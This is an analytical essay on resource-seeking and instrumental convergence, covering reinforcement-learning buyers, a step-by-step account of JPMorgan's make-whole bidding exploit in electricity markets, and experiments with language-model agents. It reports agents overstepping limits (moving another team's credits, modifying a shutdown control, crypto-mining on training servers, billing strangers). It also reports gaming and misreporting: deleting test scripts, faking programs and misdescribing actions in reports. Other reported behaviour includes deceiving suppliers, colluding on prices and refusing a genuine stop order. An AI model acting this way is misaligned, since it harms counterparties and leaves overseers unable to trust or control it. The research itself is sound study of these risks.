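*Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used reinforcement learning to model buyers in the rationing game. Two shops that each needed 50 units shared a supply of 90, and each could request up to 100. Standard reinforcement-learning agents learned to request 100. University students who had played the same game in a laboratory mostly requested between 60 and 80.

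So a learned agent with an ordinary objective requested as much as its interface allowed, at a rival's expense. It gained nothing, because the rival had learned to do the same and each received 45 units. By the same reasoning, agents that could request 1,000 units would do so.

Researchers have mostly tested whether language-model buyers over-order when nobody is competing with them for stock. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, simulated a supply chain of four companies: a factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. A separate copy of the same model ran each company, with the goal of minimising the whole chain's cost. The agents received a warning that a typhoon had a 50 per cent chance of closing the port between the factory and the importer, and later an update that raised or lowered that probability.

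| Who placed the orders | Extra units ordered when the forecast worsened | Effect of having warnings on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule that adds the expected shortage | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 |

For comparison, the chains cost between about 590 and 1,050 in normal weather. The increases for the two GPT models could be due to chance, since there were only ten demand patterns, but with the warnings the two Claude chains cost more on all ten. On average, none of the four chains gained from the warnings even when the port did close. In the three that over-ordered, the retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although their goods did not come directly through the port.

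This over-ordering made the language models' score worse, so it is poor evidence for instrumental convergence. The learned buyers, by contrast, inflated their orders because they benefited from doing so.

*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a drug market in which a language model bought medicines for a group of healthcare providers. Running out cost the providers more than holding spare stock, so the buyer had a reason to stockpile. When a simulated regulator warned of possible shortages early instead of waiting for confirmation, average stockpiling rose from 7.7 to 16.9 per cent, while total supply hardly changed. There was only one buyer, so it had no rival to take stock from.

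In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested three smaller models in another four-company chain with a public message board. Their orders varied much more than customer demand, largely because they often ordered nothing for a few periods and then placed a large order. A keyword search flagged five messages as possible hoarding, but all were harmless. The software blocked 9 of 864 orders, nearly all because the company couldn't afford them. When Amar reran games with the same customer demand, one company's order variability changed 17-fold. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) also warns that these agents' decisions can vary when demand doesn't, so a few runs are weak evidence of what a model will usually order.

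### How bids feed another optimiser

In many electricity markets, the grid operator collects offers for the next day and feeds them into an optimiser that picks the cheapest combination of power plants to meet demand. According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, the most expensive plant selected in California sets the price that all the selected plants receive.

The program also has to account for physical limits. A gas plant can't run below a certain minimum output and takes time to raise or lower its output. The program may therefore select a plant to run during hours when the market price is below the plant's offer. To keep the owner from losing money, the operator adds a make-whole payment. If a plant offered power at $50 per MWh and the price turns out to be $30, the operator pays an extra $20 per MWh. The operator bases this payment on the plant's offer, which can be higher than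 its real cost.

### Following one JPMorgan strategy

The best-documented abuse of these payments appears in *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets. A subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan controlled ageing gas plants in southern California that cost about $45 per MWh to run, while next-day prices averaged $30 to $35. In September 2010, the subsidiary began using the following strategy at two units in Huntington Beach.

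1. For the plant's minimum output, it asked about $90 per MWh, which was twice the estimated cost and the most the rules allowed.
2. For any output above the minimum, it bid −$30 per MWh, the lowest price allowed. In other words, it offered to pay the operator to take the power.
3. The operator's program weighed the two bids together, found the plant cheap on average and selected it for the next day.
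4. On the day itself, the subsidiary priced the extra output slightly above the current market price. The operator could get that power more cheaply elsewhere, so it told the plant to drop to minimum output, and the subsidiary bought back what it had sold.
5. Dropping to the minimum set one factor in the payment formula to zero. The subsidiary then received its full $90 for the minimum output, on top of what remained of its market revenue.

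Suppose a plant offers 100 MWh at $90 per MWh and another 100 MWh at −$30 per MWh, an average of $30. It sells all 200 MWh at the market price of $32 per MWh, for $6,400, and buys back 100 MWh for $3,200. Running at minimum output costs $4,500, so it would lose $1,300 in an ordinary market. With the make-whole payment of $9,000, it makes a profit of $7,700.

The real figures follow the same pattern. On 22 September 2010, one unit earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run, but a make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. Over the seven months to March 2011, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments. These figures exclude the rent on the plants.

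FERC's investigators examined 12 strategies in California and the Midwest. One exploited the fact that the program planned only one day at a time. The subsidiary bid −$30 per MWh for the last hours of one day, and the program ordered a lot of power. The subsidiary then asked $999 for midnight to 2 a.m. the next day, when the market price was about $12. The plants couldn't stop instantly, so the program had to keep buying their power at the higher price. Planning models that ignore what happens after their last period make similar mistakes, but in this case another party profited from them.

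JPMorgan's subsidiary agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and returned $125 million in alleged profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. The case shows which bids a profit objective rewarded under those rules, and these bids consisted only of prices and schedules that any automated bidder could also submit. Because people designed them, the case doesn't show what an AI system would do. The subsidiary received daily reports of what the programs had accepted, and FERC's investigators concluded that it could usually predict the results by testing its strategies. A learning algorithm could train on the same reports, if its reward included the make-whole payments.

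### Payment for the wrong thing

Markets also pay for services that are hard to check. Contingency reserve is capacity kept ready in case a power station or line fails, so a provider may collect payments for months before anyone needs it. According to the AER, Australia's energy regulator, the operator of the Hornsdale battery in South Australia admitted that it took payment between 23 July and 14 November 2019 for reserve it could not have delivered. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered a penalty of 900,000 Australian dollars, which both sides had agreed to.

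This was probably not gaming. InDaily's *SA's big battery operator fined over rules breach* (2022) attributes the failure to a software glitch. But a bidding system that learned only from payments would not have learned to correct the glitch, because the payments continued. The problem extended beyond one battery. The AER reports that another company, CS Energy, paid $200,000 in 2021 over similar allegations, and that the regulator later took subsidiaries of the energy company AGL to court.

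In 2012, PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, began sending batteries a fast signal to charge or discharge. The signal balanced out over a few minutes so that the batteries wouldn't fill up or run empty. As more batteries joined, this balancing sometimes made them work against what the grid needed, even though they were doing what PJM had asked. PJM limited their share of the service and changed the signal in 2017. The specification gap was in the service, and batteries could earn money from it without anyone looking for a loophole.

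### High prices without an agreement

Bidders can also gain by holding back output. *Learning and Calibrating* includes a market in which each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price is 2.4 minus 0.04 times the total. Production is free. With two firms, each produces 20 units at equilibrium, so the price is 0.8 and each earns a profit of 16. If both produced only 15, the price would be 1.2 and each would earn 18.

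That higher profit is unstable if firms care only about the present round. When one firm produces 15 units, the other does best by producing 22.5, which earns it 20.25. But if both then return to 20 units permanently, the cheating firm gains 2.25 once and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if the firm's discount factor is above about 0.53 per round. A short horizon discourages collusion here, just as it discouraged the cooling controller from buying equipment.

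The standard learned agents in this market came close to the equilibrium of 20 units, with no sign of collusion, so learning algorithms don't always find the high price. Amar cites Calvano and colleagues, who found that pricing agents trained by reinforcement learning did learn to collude, and Fish and colleagues, who found the same with language models. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that firms run by language models, when choosing how much of several goods to produce, divided up the markets without being told to collude.

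In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), language models bid for shares of a fixed resource. Shares are proportional to bids, as in the rationing game, but bidders pay what they bid. For two bidders who each value the whole resource at 2, this stops the escalation at an equilibrium where each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, they would get the same shares and each would earn 0.9.

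Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round moved to the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total profit over ten rounds settled on low bids, but their prompt had explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised them to punish rivals who took advantage. Without this advice, agents with a long horizon changed their actions only slowly. When there were more bidders and each could see only the total, they didn't reach the cooperative outcome. These results show that the models can follow a collusive strategy, but are weaker evidence that they would invent one.

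When models can exchange messages, some openly propose collusion. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* quotes a seller run by the model Grok 4 suggesting to the others, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". None of Amar's agents proposed a deal involving money, but their instructions banned such deals and told them the organiser enforced and recorded the rules.

None of these experiments simulates a working electricity market, although Yao and colleagues say that language-model agents are beginning to manage generators, batteries and large buildings in such markets. A simple example shows how a battery's bidding software could earn more by selling less. Suppose the price is $300 per MWh when the battery is idle and falls by $2 for each MWh it sells. Selling 100 MWh earns $10,000, while selling 75 MWh earns $11,250. If the battery's owner also has a gas plant selling 400 MWh, the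 owner earns the most when the battery sells nothing. The gas plant then brings in $120,000, compared with $71,250 from both if the battery sells 75 MWh.

An optimiser scored on the owner's total profit would therefore leave equipment idle and raise everyone's electricity bill. This behaviour looks nothing like gathering resources. It is also hard to detect, because an operator may legitimately hold back a battery's energy when it expects a better price later.

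### Profit-seeking with a narrow outlet

Whether any of this counts as resource-seeking depends partly on whose permission matters, and the three grades of behaviour are based on the owner's permission. JPMorgan's executives received a spreadsheet projecting profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion through 2018 from bids of this kind. Software that made the same bids for a willing owner would fall under grade 1, heavy use of allotted resources, even though electricity customers paid for it. The specification gap was in the market operator's rules.

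In one of the strategies, the subsidiary went further and raised a Michigan plant's stated minimum running time from 4 hours to 20. According to FERC's investigators, the real minimum was 4 hours and the change broke the market's rules. The change would have brought in about $2.5 million for gas costing $123,000, but a human operator overrode the program. If an automated bidder did this, it would be close to grade 3, because no owner could legitimately authorise a false entry.

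The rationing game partly passes the test for convergence, because inflating orders helps buyers with several different objectives. A shop that maximises profit, a hospital that minimises shortages and a charity that gives medicine away would all gain from it, though a warehouse scored only on low storage costs would not. But the buyers in this game seek only more of the goods they already need. They have no use for the supplier's computers or bank account, and the game has no variable for acquiring them.

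The electricity bidder comes closer to broad resource-seeking in one respect, since it gathers money, which would help with almost any goal. But money is the bidding program's score, and the program usually has no way to spend what it earns. Its profit-seeking can be very costly to others, but it is limited to the bids it submits.

Besides submitting bids, JPMorgan's staff could make phone calls and decide which documents to send, so they pursued the same objective in their dealings with the people supervising the market. When California's market monitor asked about the reasons for their bids, they said they wanted the operator to select the plants and to respond to current prices, and did not mention the make-whole payments. The grid operator later fined the company $486,000 for what it considered late delivery of profit records.

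### What containment costs

Market operators and suppliers can limit all these behaviours. For shortages, Lee and colleagues suggest allocating stock by past sales instead of current orders, as General Motors did with its dealers. This removes the reward for inflating an order at the last minute, but it gives too little to a shop whose customers have only recently arrived. A shop that expects a shortage could also gain by discounting heavily beforehand to build up its sales record.

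Contracts can also restrict changes to orders. Lee and colleagues describe a common form in which a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30 per cent four weeks later and by up to 15 per cent four weeks after that, and must then buy the final amount. This prevents the buyer from responding to a real surge in demand. Sharing information about stock prevents runs on goods that aren't scarce, but it can make a real shortage worse. Staff in the stores that Bray and colleagues studied could see exactly how little the warehouse had left.

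Position limits, which cap how much one participant may order, hold or bid for, would reduce the gain from either kind of strategy, but they would also stop a large buyer from meeting a real need. Limits on bid prices have a similar weakness. JPMorgan's subsidiary bid at the highest and lowest prices allowed, so those limits determined how much it could make but did not prevent the strategy. A tighter cap would have reduced its earnings, but would also underpay any plant whose real costs exceeded the operator's estimate.

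California ISO, the state's grid operator, presents the case as a success for monitoring in *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). It noticed the bids in January 2011, about four months after they began, and quickly had the rules changed. A rule that pays plants the market price when the grid can't operate without them avoided $227 million in excess costs in 2012, nearly all of it from JPMorgan's units. But the subsidiary began 10 of its 12 strategies during the investigation, and the operators in California and the Midwest had to ask for five urgent rule changes. Software that tests bids every day might find new gaps in the rules faster than a regulator can approve fixes, though it would leave a more complete record.

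Rule changes also affect people who did nothing wrong. After PJM changed its signal, battery owners complained that they had built their batteries for a less demanding service.

FERC's order states that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive", so the agency's rule against manipulation depends on deception and the bidder's state of mind. The rule worked against a trading desk whose emails and presentations were evidence of its intent, but it will be harder to apply to a learned bidder whose owner asked only for profit.

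Penalties deter an optimiser only if its objective includes them. JPMorgan's subsidiary paid a total of $410 million over alleged profits of $125 million. Leaving aside legal costs and reputational damage, a bidder facing those amounts would expect to gain if the chance of being caught was below about 30 per cent. Bidding software trained only on market payments would behave as if that chance were zero.

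## Language-model agents given business or plant goals

Bidding software can only submit bids, but JPMorgan's traders could also phone the grid operator and choose which documents to send it. A language-model agent is a large language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and running code, so its range of possible actions is closer to the traders'.

A language-model agent has much broader information about the world than a plant controller does, because its model was trained on text about budgets, suppliers and staff complaints. It can therefore connect a warm hall with next year's equipment budget even if nobody programmed that link.

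People usually state a language-model agent's goal in words. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller had a reward in kilowatt-hours and 83 constraints, while a company might tell an agent to keep energy costs down and follow the purchasing policy. An agent that understands the policy can apply it to cases nobody listed, which a controller bound only by inequalities can't do. But a written rule doesn't remove the forbidden action from the agent's tools, so the agent can still break the rule, whereas a solver can't return a plan that breaks one of its hard constraints.

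Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has built two business tests that show how wide an agent's range of actions can be. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business received tools including a US bank account, a debit card and the ability to start sub-agents.

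| System | What it can do | What it can acquire directly |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling controller | set 12 values within fixed ranges | nothing |
| Alibaba's ordering policy | choose a quantity for each product and warehouse | stock |
| Vending-Bench 2 agent | search the web, write emails, order goods, restock the machine | simulated stock and money, deals with suppliers |
| Make Me a Million-Bench agent | make payments, use a browser, send emails, publish websites, start sub-agents | real money, online services, extra agents |

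The agents in the last two rows meet most of the conditions for seeking resources beyond their task. They can acquire resources, and they know enough to see how doing so would help. Experiments are needed to show whether they act this way.

### Keeping two quantities steady

Before putting such an agent in charge of a plant, an operator would first want to know whether it can hold a level steady, as a thermostat does. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played ten games of 100 steps in several simple simulations. At every step it received the full history of its actions and rewards and returned one or two whole numbers.

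Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to keep near a target. When they had two independent levels, each with a target of 100, they often started well and then drifted. In one game, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second at nearly every step until it was more than 220 above its target. In another game, the additions kept growing. At step 99, the model added 325 units to a level that was already more than 10,000 above its target. It gained 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting.

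A third simulation had two stocks to build up, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance between them. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten of its units into the first stock at every step from the eleventh onwards. By the last step, those ten units were earning about 0.9 points when they would have earned 6.3 in the second stock, and the imbalance penalty was 460 points a step.

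Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimiser, and the charts would look much the same. But the rewards heavily penalised what the models were doing, so a system optimising those rewards would have stopped. The researchers also point out that this isn't specification gaming, since no loophole in the rewards earned it a high score. They suggest, as one explanation, that the models were continuing the pattern of their own recent answers. In the two-stock simulation, a hint in the prompt about the need for balance helped, but some games still went wrong.

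The experiment therefore provides little evidence about instrumental convergence, as with the over-ordering before simulated typhoons, because acquiring more made the score worse in both cases. The behaviour still matters to a plant operator, because it could make a tank overflow whatever its cause. The researchers describe patterns but don't give failure rates, and newer models stay on course for far longer. Even so, an ordinary control loop has an advantage here, because it makes smaller corrections as the error shrinks.

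### When breaking a rule would finish the job

To test the theory directly, researchers have to offer an agent something that would help with its task but that it isn't allowed to take. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with seven simulated office computing jobs. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent is supposed to scale down some services and request an extension. Its tools also let it move credits from another team's budget, though it needs the finance department's approval to do so. This is much like the careless access to the loading dock's schedule.

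Other jobs offered a better-equipped account for reserving computing time, or a way to disable a scheduled shutdown. Ten models did each job three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the accounts and files afterwards, so the main result did not depend on how the agent described its actions.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. These figures, calculated from the published differences, show that the rate varied a lot between versions.

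| Version of the job | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 1.9% |
| Same, but with success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Between the two permitted versions, the rate at which agents took the shortcut fell from 8.1 to 0.5 per cent when the researchers made it useless. The agents seem to have taken the shortcut largely because it helped, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts.

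In other respects the behaviour was modest. About 18 of the 86 runs were in versions that permitted the shortcut, so the agents didn't exceed their authority. When the official route was blocked and only the forbidden one could finish the job, agents still avoided it in more than four out of five runs. In one run with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after scaling down its services. It moved 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would reconcile the accounts later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

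In a simulation, GLM-5.1 broke a rule to acquire a resource, which is grade 3 behaviour. It took exactly the amount it was short of for the task, and the task didn't reward a larger balance. The case therefore supports the local form of instrumental convergence but doesn't show a tendency to keep accumulating.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a follow-up on the three jobs with the most shortcuts, the Gemini models took the forbidden route in 13 of 18 runs when the official one was blocked. Any one of three small changes cut this to 4 of 18: a reminder of the policy, a clearer limit in the prompt, or an approved way to report that the job was stuck. The last takes little effort to add, but a company could easily forget it.

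### Given the run of a computer

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether models would acquire more than a task needed. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave each a series of maintenance tasks, such as creating a user account or securing remote access. A model that gave itself extra privileges while creating the account would count as seeking power. Another language model read the logs of all 2,800 tasks and flagged 51, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags.

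That is a rate of about 1.4 per cent. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6 per cent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Gemini often started the next task in a visible queue before being assigned it, guessing the instructions from the task's name. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of the flagged cases to hallucination, so the rate of deliberate power-seeking may be lower still. To confirm that their method could detect power-seeking, they told a model outright to acquire privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged every run.

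In some conditions, the researchers warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. The rate of flagged power-seeking was 1 per cent with this warning alone and 2 per cent without it. The difference may be due to chance, but a strong self-preservation motive should have raised the rate. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to failed tasks and trying to fix them, and it said openly that it was doing so.

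Exploiting gaps in the tests was a bigger problem. GPT-5.2 deleted the test script after failing for 15 turns to set up a server. GPT-5 mini, unable to build a database program, wrote a fake one that gave the answers the test expected. Both are grade 2 behaviour. Grok 4 Fast, which had the cleanest record, gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and never looked at the test files.

In both studies, agents misbehaved more when the ordinary way of doing a task failed. Azarm and colleagues found power-seeking in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. In the paperclip story, by contrast, the AI acquires resources because things are going well and it could always do a little more.

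The models also sometimes refused a genuine order to stop, which arrived mid-task with the correct security code. GPT-5.2 rejected it in about 40 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70 per cent, usually because they judged the message unverified or an attack. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking. Developers train models to be suspicious of instructions from unknown sources, and this may be as good an explanation for the refusals as a drive to continue the task. Whatever the cause, a plant's emergency stop should cut off the agent's access directly, so that it works even if the agent rejects the order.

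Some researchers have a judge model score written answers instead. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), for example, the judge rates each response from 0 to 1 for goals nobody requested, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. A written answer is weaker evidence than a changed bank balance, because a model may describe a plan it would not carry out.

### A year with a vending machine

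None of those tasks rewarded getting more without limit. Running a business for profit does, and the standard test of it has become the simulated vending machine that Backlund and Petersson introduced in *Vending-Bench* (2025). In the worst run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and tried to close the business, its only source of income, after about 18 simulated days. It then sent emails protesting about fees charged after the closure. This behaviour was very different from that of the resource-gathering agent Omohundro described.

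In the current version, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location. It finds suppliers on the web, negotiates with them by email and restocks the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. As of late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance at the end of the simulated year, $15,515.

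The objective counts only cash, so an agent that plans well should let its stock run down in the final weeks, as in the workshop's four-week plan. Sales from one machine also limit how much stock is worth buying. The agent can still gain by paying suppliers less than it agreed to or by weakening competitors, and the worrying behaviour has appeared in these two areas.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers, though none colluded on prices. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428 on average and Claude Opus 5.5 only $9,235, so deception didn't guarantee a good result. Andon Labs attributes the best scores to steady work throughout the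 year and good purchase prices.

Of these, keeping unpaid goods is the closest to grade 3. The owner authorised the agent to buy stock, but no owner could legitimately authorise it to keep someone else's goods. Inventing a rival's quote is harder to grade, because the agent is allowed to use the email account and is supposed to negotiate.

A competitive version, the arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells one price war over bottled water that each agent bought for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell for at least $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Claude Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to the company's management to demand that it be punished.

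According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six arena runs. At one point it identified that fixing prices could break US competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour by three earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards them. It suggests that models misbehave if their training environment rewards it, but rationalise what they do because they appear not to want to think of themselves as bad. Vending-Bench scores agents only on money, so power would be useful to them only as an instrumental goal, a way to earn more.

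### What the prompt and the set-up contribute

Vending-Bench 2 gave these agents the goal of making money. Its instructions state that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". The arena also gave agents very little reason to expect consequences. They could write to a management address for help, but according to Сизов, they always got a reply that management had received the report and might or might not act, and management never intervened.

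People disagree about how much a simulated setting excuses deception. Some argue that decent people bluff in board games, so it is acceptable for a model that can tell a simulation from reality to bluff in a simulation. Others reply that an honest model would not deceive anyone in either setting, and that a test of honesty has to include a reason to lie. The first argument depends on models reliably knowing which setting they are in, which is hard for an agent that perceives the world through text.

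The objective alone doesn't determine the behaviour, however. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors, and found no cases of the deception or power-seeking they had shown. The model also earned less. Any correct solver would return the same plan for a given linear program, or an equally good one, whereas a language model's earlier training affects which profitable actions it will take.

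Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from its paper, including how the simulation sets demand. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also ordered in small quantities, missed wholesale discounts and came twelfth. A model's caution or ruthlessness in the simulation may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop. In the office jobs, by contrast, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, though a model might suspect one without mentioning it.

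A language model may be the wrong tool for the narrower job of keeping vending machines stocked. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a rule-based inventory controller.

### Real money

Two experiments in 2026 gave agents real funds. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately.

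The invoices were an attempt to get money from people who owed none, through a payment account the agent was allowed to use. A permissive instruction and real tools were enough to produce this behaviour. As in the office jobs, the agent turned to the worse method after losing the first one. But almost all the agents also paused themselves for most of the three days, and the model Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row. A system driven to acquire as much as possible would be unlikely to pause for so long.

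Make Me a Million-Bench ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each of 15 businesses, all of which lost money. According to Faisal, the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least, and a business that did nothing would have beaten it. Three days is too short for advertising or a website to pay for itself, so the profit objective rewarded inactivity, just as a cooling controller judged on one day's electricity bill has no reason to buy a chiller. The other two models spent more anyway. These results can't show what the same agents would do if they had a year and an already profitable business, which is when expansion would make sense.

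### Mining that the task did not need

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on a coding agent called ROME, describes a case that people often cite as an example of an AI system acquiring resources unprompted. ROME's developers were training it on software tasks with reinforcement learning when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported security violations from their training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach internal systems, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

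The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting. But the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the actions that triggered the alerts. It had diverted some of the graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency, and in one instance had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this.

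The agent clearly exceeded its remit, and did so on real equipment. At first sight this is the best grade 3 case in the record, since computing power is what Omohundro expected such systems to take. The developers call the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" is an odd word here, because an instrumental action serves a goal, and the developers also state that the tasks didn't require the behaviour.

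The mining served no obvious goal. Training rewarded the agent for software that passed its tests, and a cryptocurrency balance would not help with that. Mining also used computing power that the training needed. If it had raised the reward, it would probably have become more common as training went on, but the developers found no clear pattern over time. The account also doesn't mention the agent spending or using any proceeds.

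Imitation seems at least as likely an explanation. The developers drew their training material from about a million code repositories and from command-line sessions on developer forums, and some of it presumably involved mining. An agent that tries many commands during training might sometimes reproduce such a sequence. This is a guess, and settling it would take the full logs, or a rerun with mining disabled to see whether the agent looked for another source of money. Until then, ROME is good evidence that an agent with broad tools can take real resources without being asked, but only weak evidence that it did so to pursue its objective.

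### Agents for the control room

Companies are now selling language-model agents to industrial sites. Honeywell, which makes control systems for plants and buildings, offers agents for control rooms and facilities, and ControlRooms offers agents that help staff troubleshoot a process. How much such a product can acquire depends on which systems it can write to at a particular site and who has to approve what it writes, not on whether it is called an "agent" or "autonomous".

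An agent can troubleshoot a plant with read access alone. It can compare sensor histories with maintenance records and suggest that a valve is sticking, and an operator then decides what to do. The agent could still influence the plant through the operator, and if its developers trained it on how often operators accept its suggestions, they would reward persuasive advice as well as correct advice.

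Many sites will want a person to approve the agent's proposed actions, such as a new setpoint or a work order, but that person needs accurate information. In the office jobs, some agents' final reports misdescribed what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer a "finance-approved credit transfer", and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had avoided bypassing a shutdown control that it had in fact modified. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches don't prove deliberate deception. Deliberate or not, they would mislead a supervisor who approves work from the agent's own summary, so the approval screen should show records from the equipment and the accounts.

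If a site lets the agent change setpoints without approval, the site can apply the same checks it would use for the cooling controller's setpoints. Despite its broad knowledge of the world, the agent could then act on the plant only through a dozen bounded numbers. Testing a vendor's claim about energy savings would require a comparison like the one Luo and colleagues made, with the agent and well-tuned rules taking turns controlling the same equipment.

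An agent can do far more with access to maintenance and purchasing systems than with control of setpoints, even though that access looks less dangerous than control of a valve. An agent that can file work orders can get a new chiller bought by reporting that the old one is failing. A spending limit and a required buyer's signature would help, but the buyer also needs a way to check the old chiller without asking the agent.
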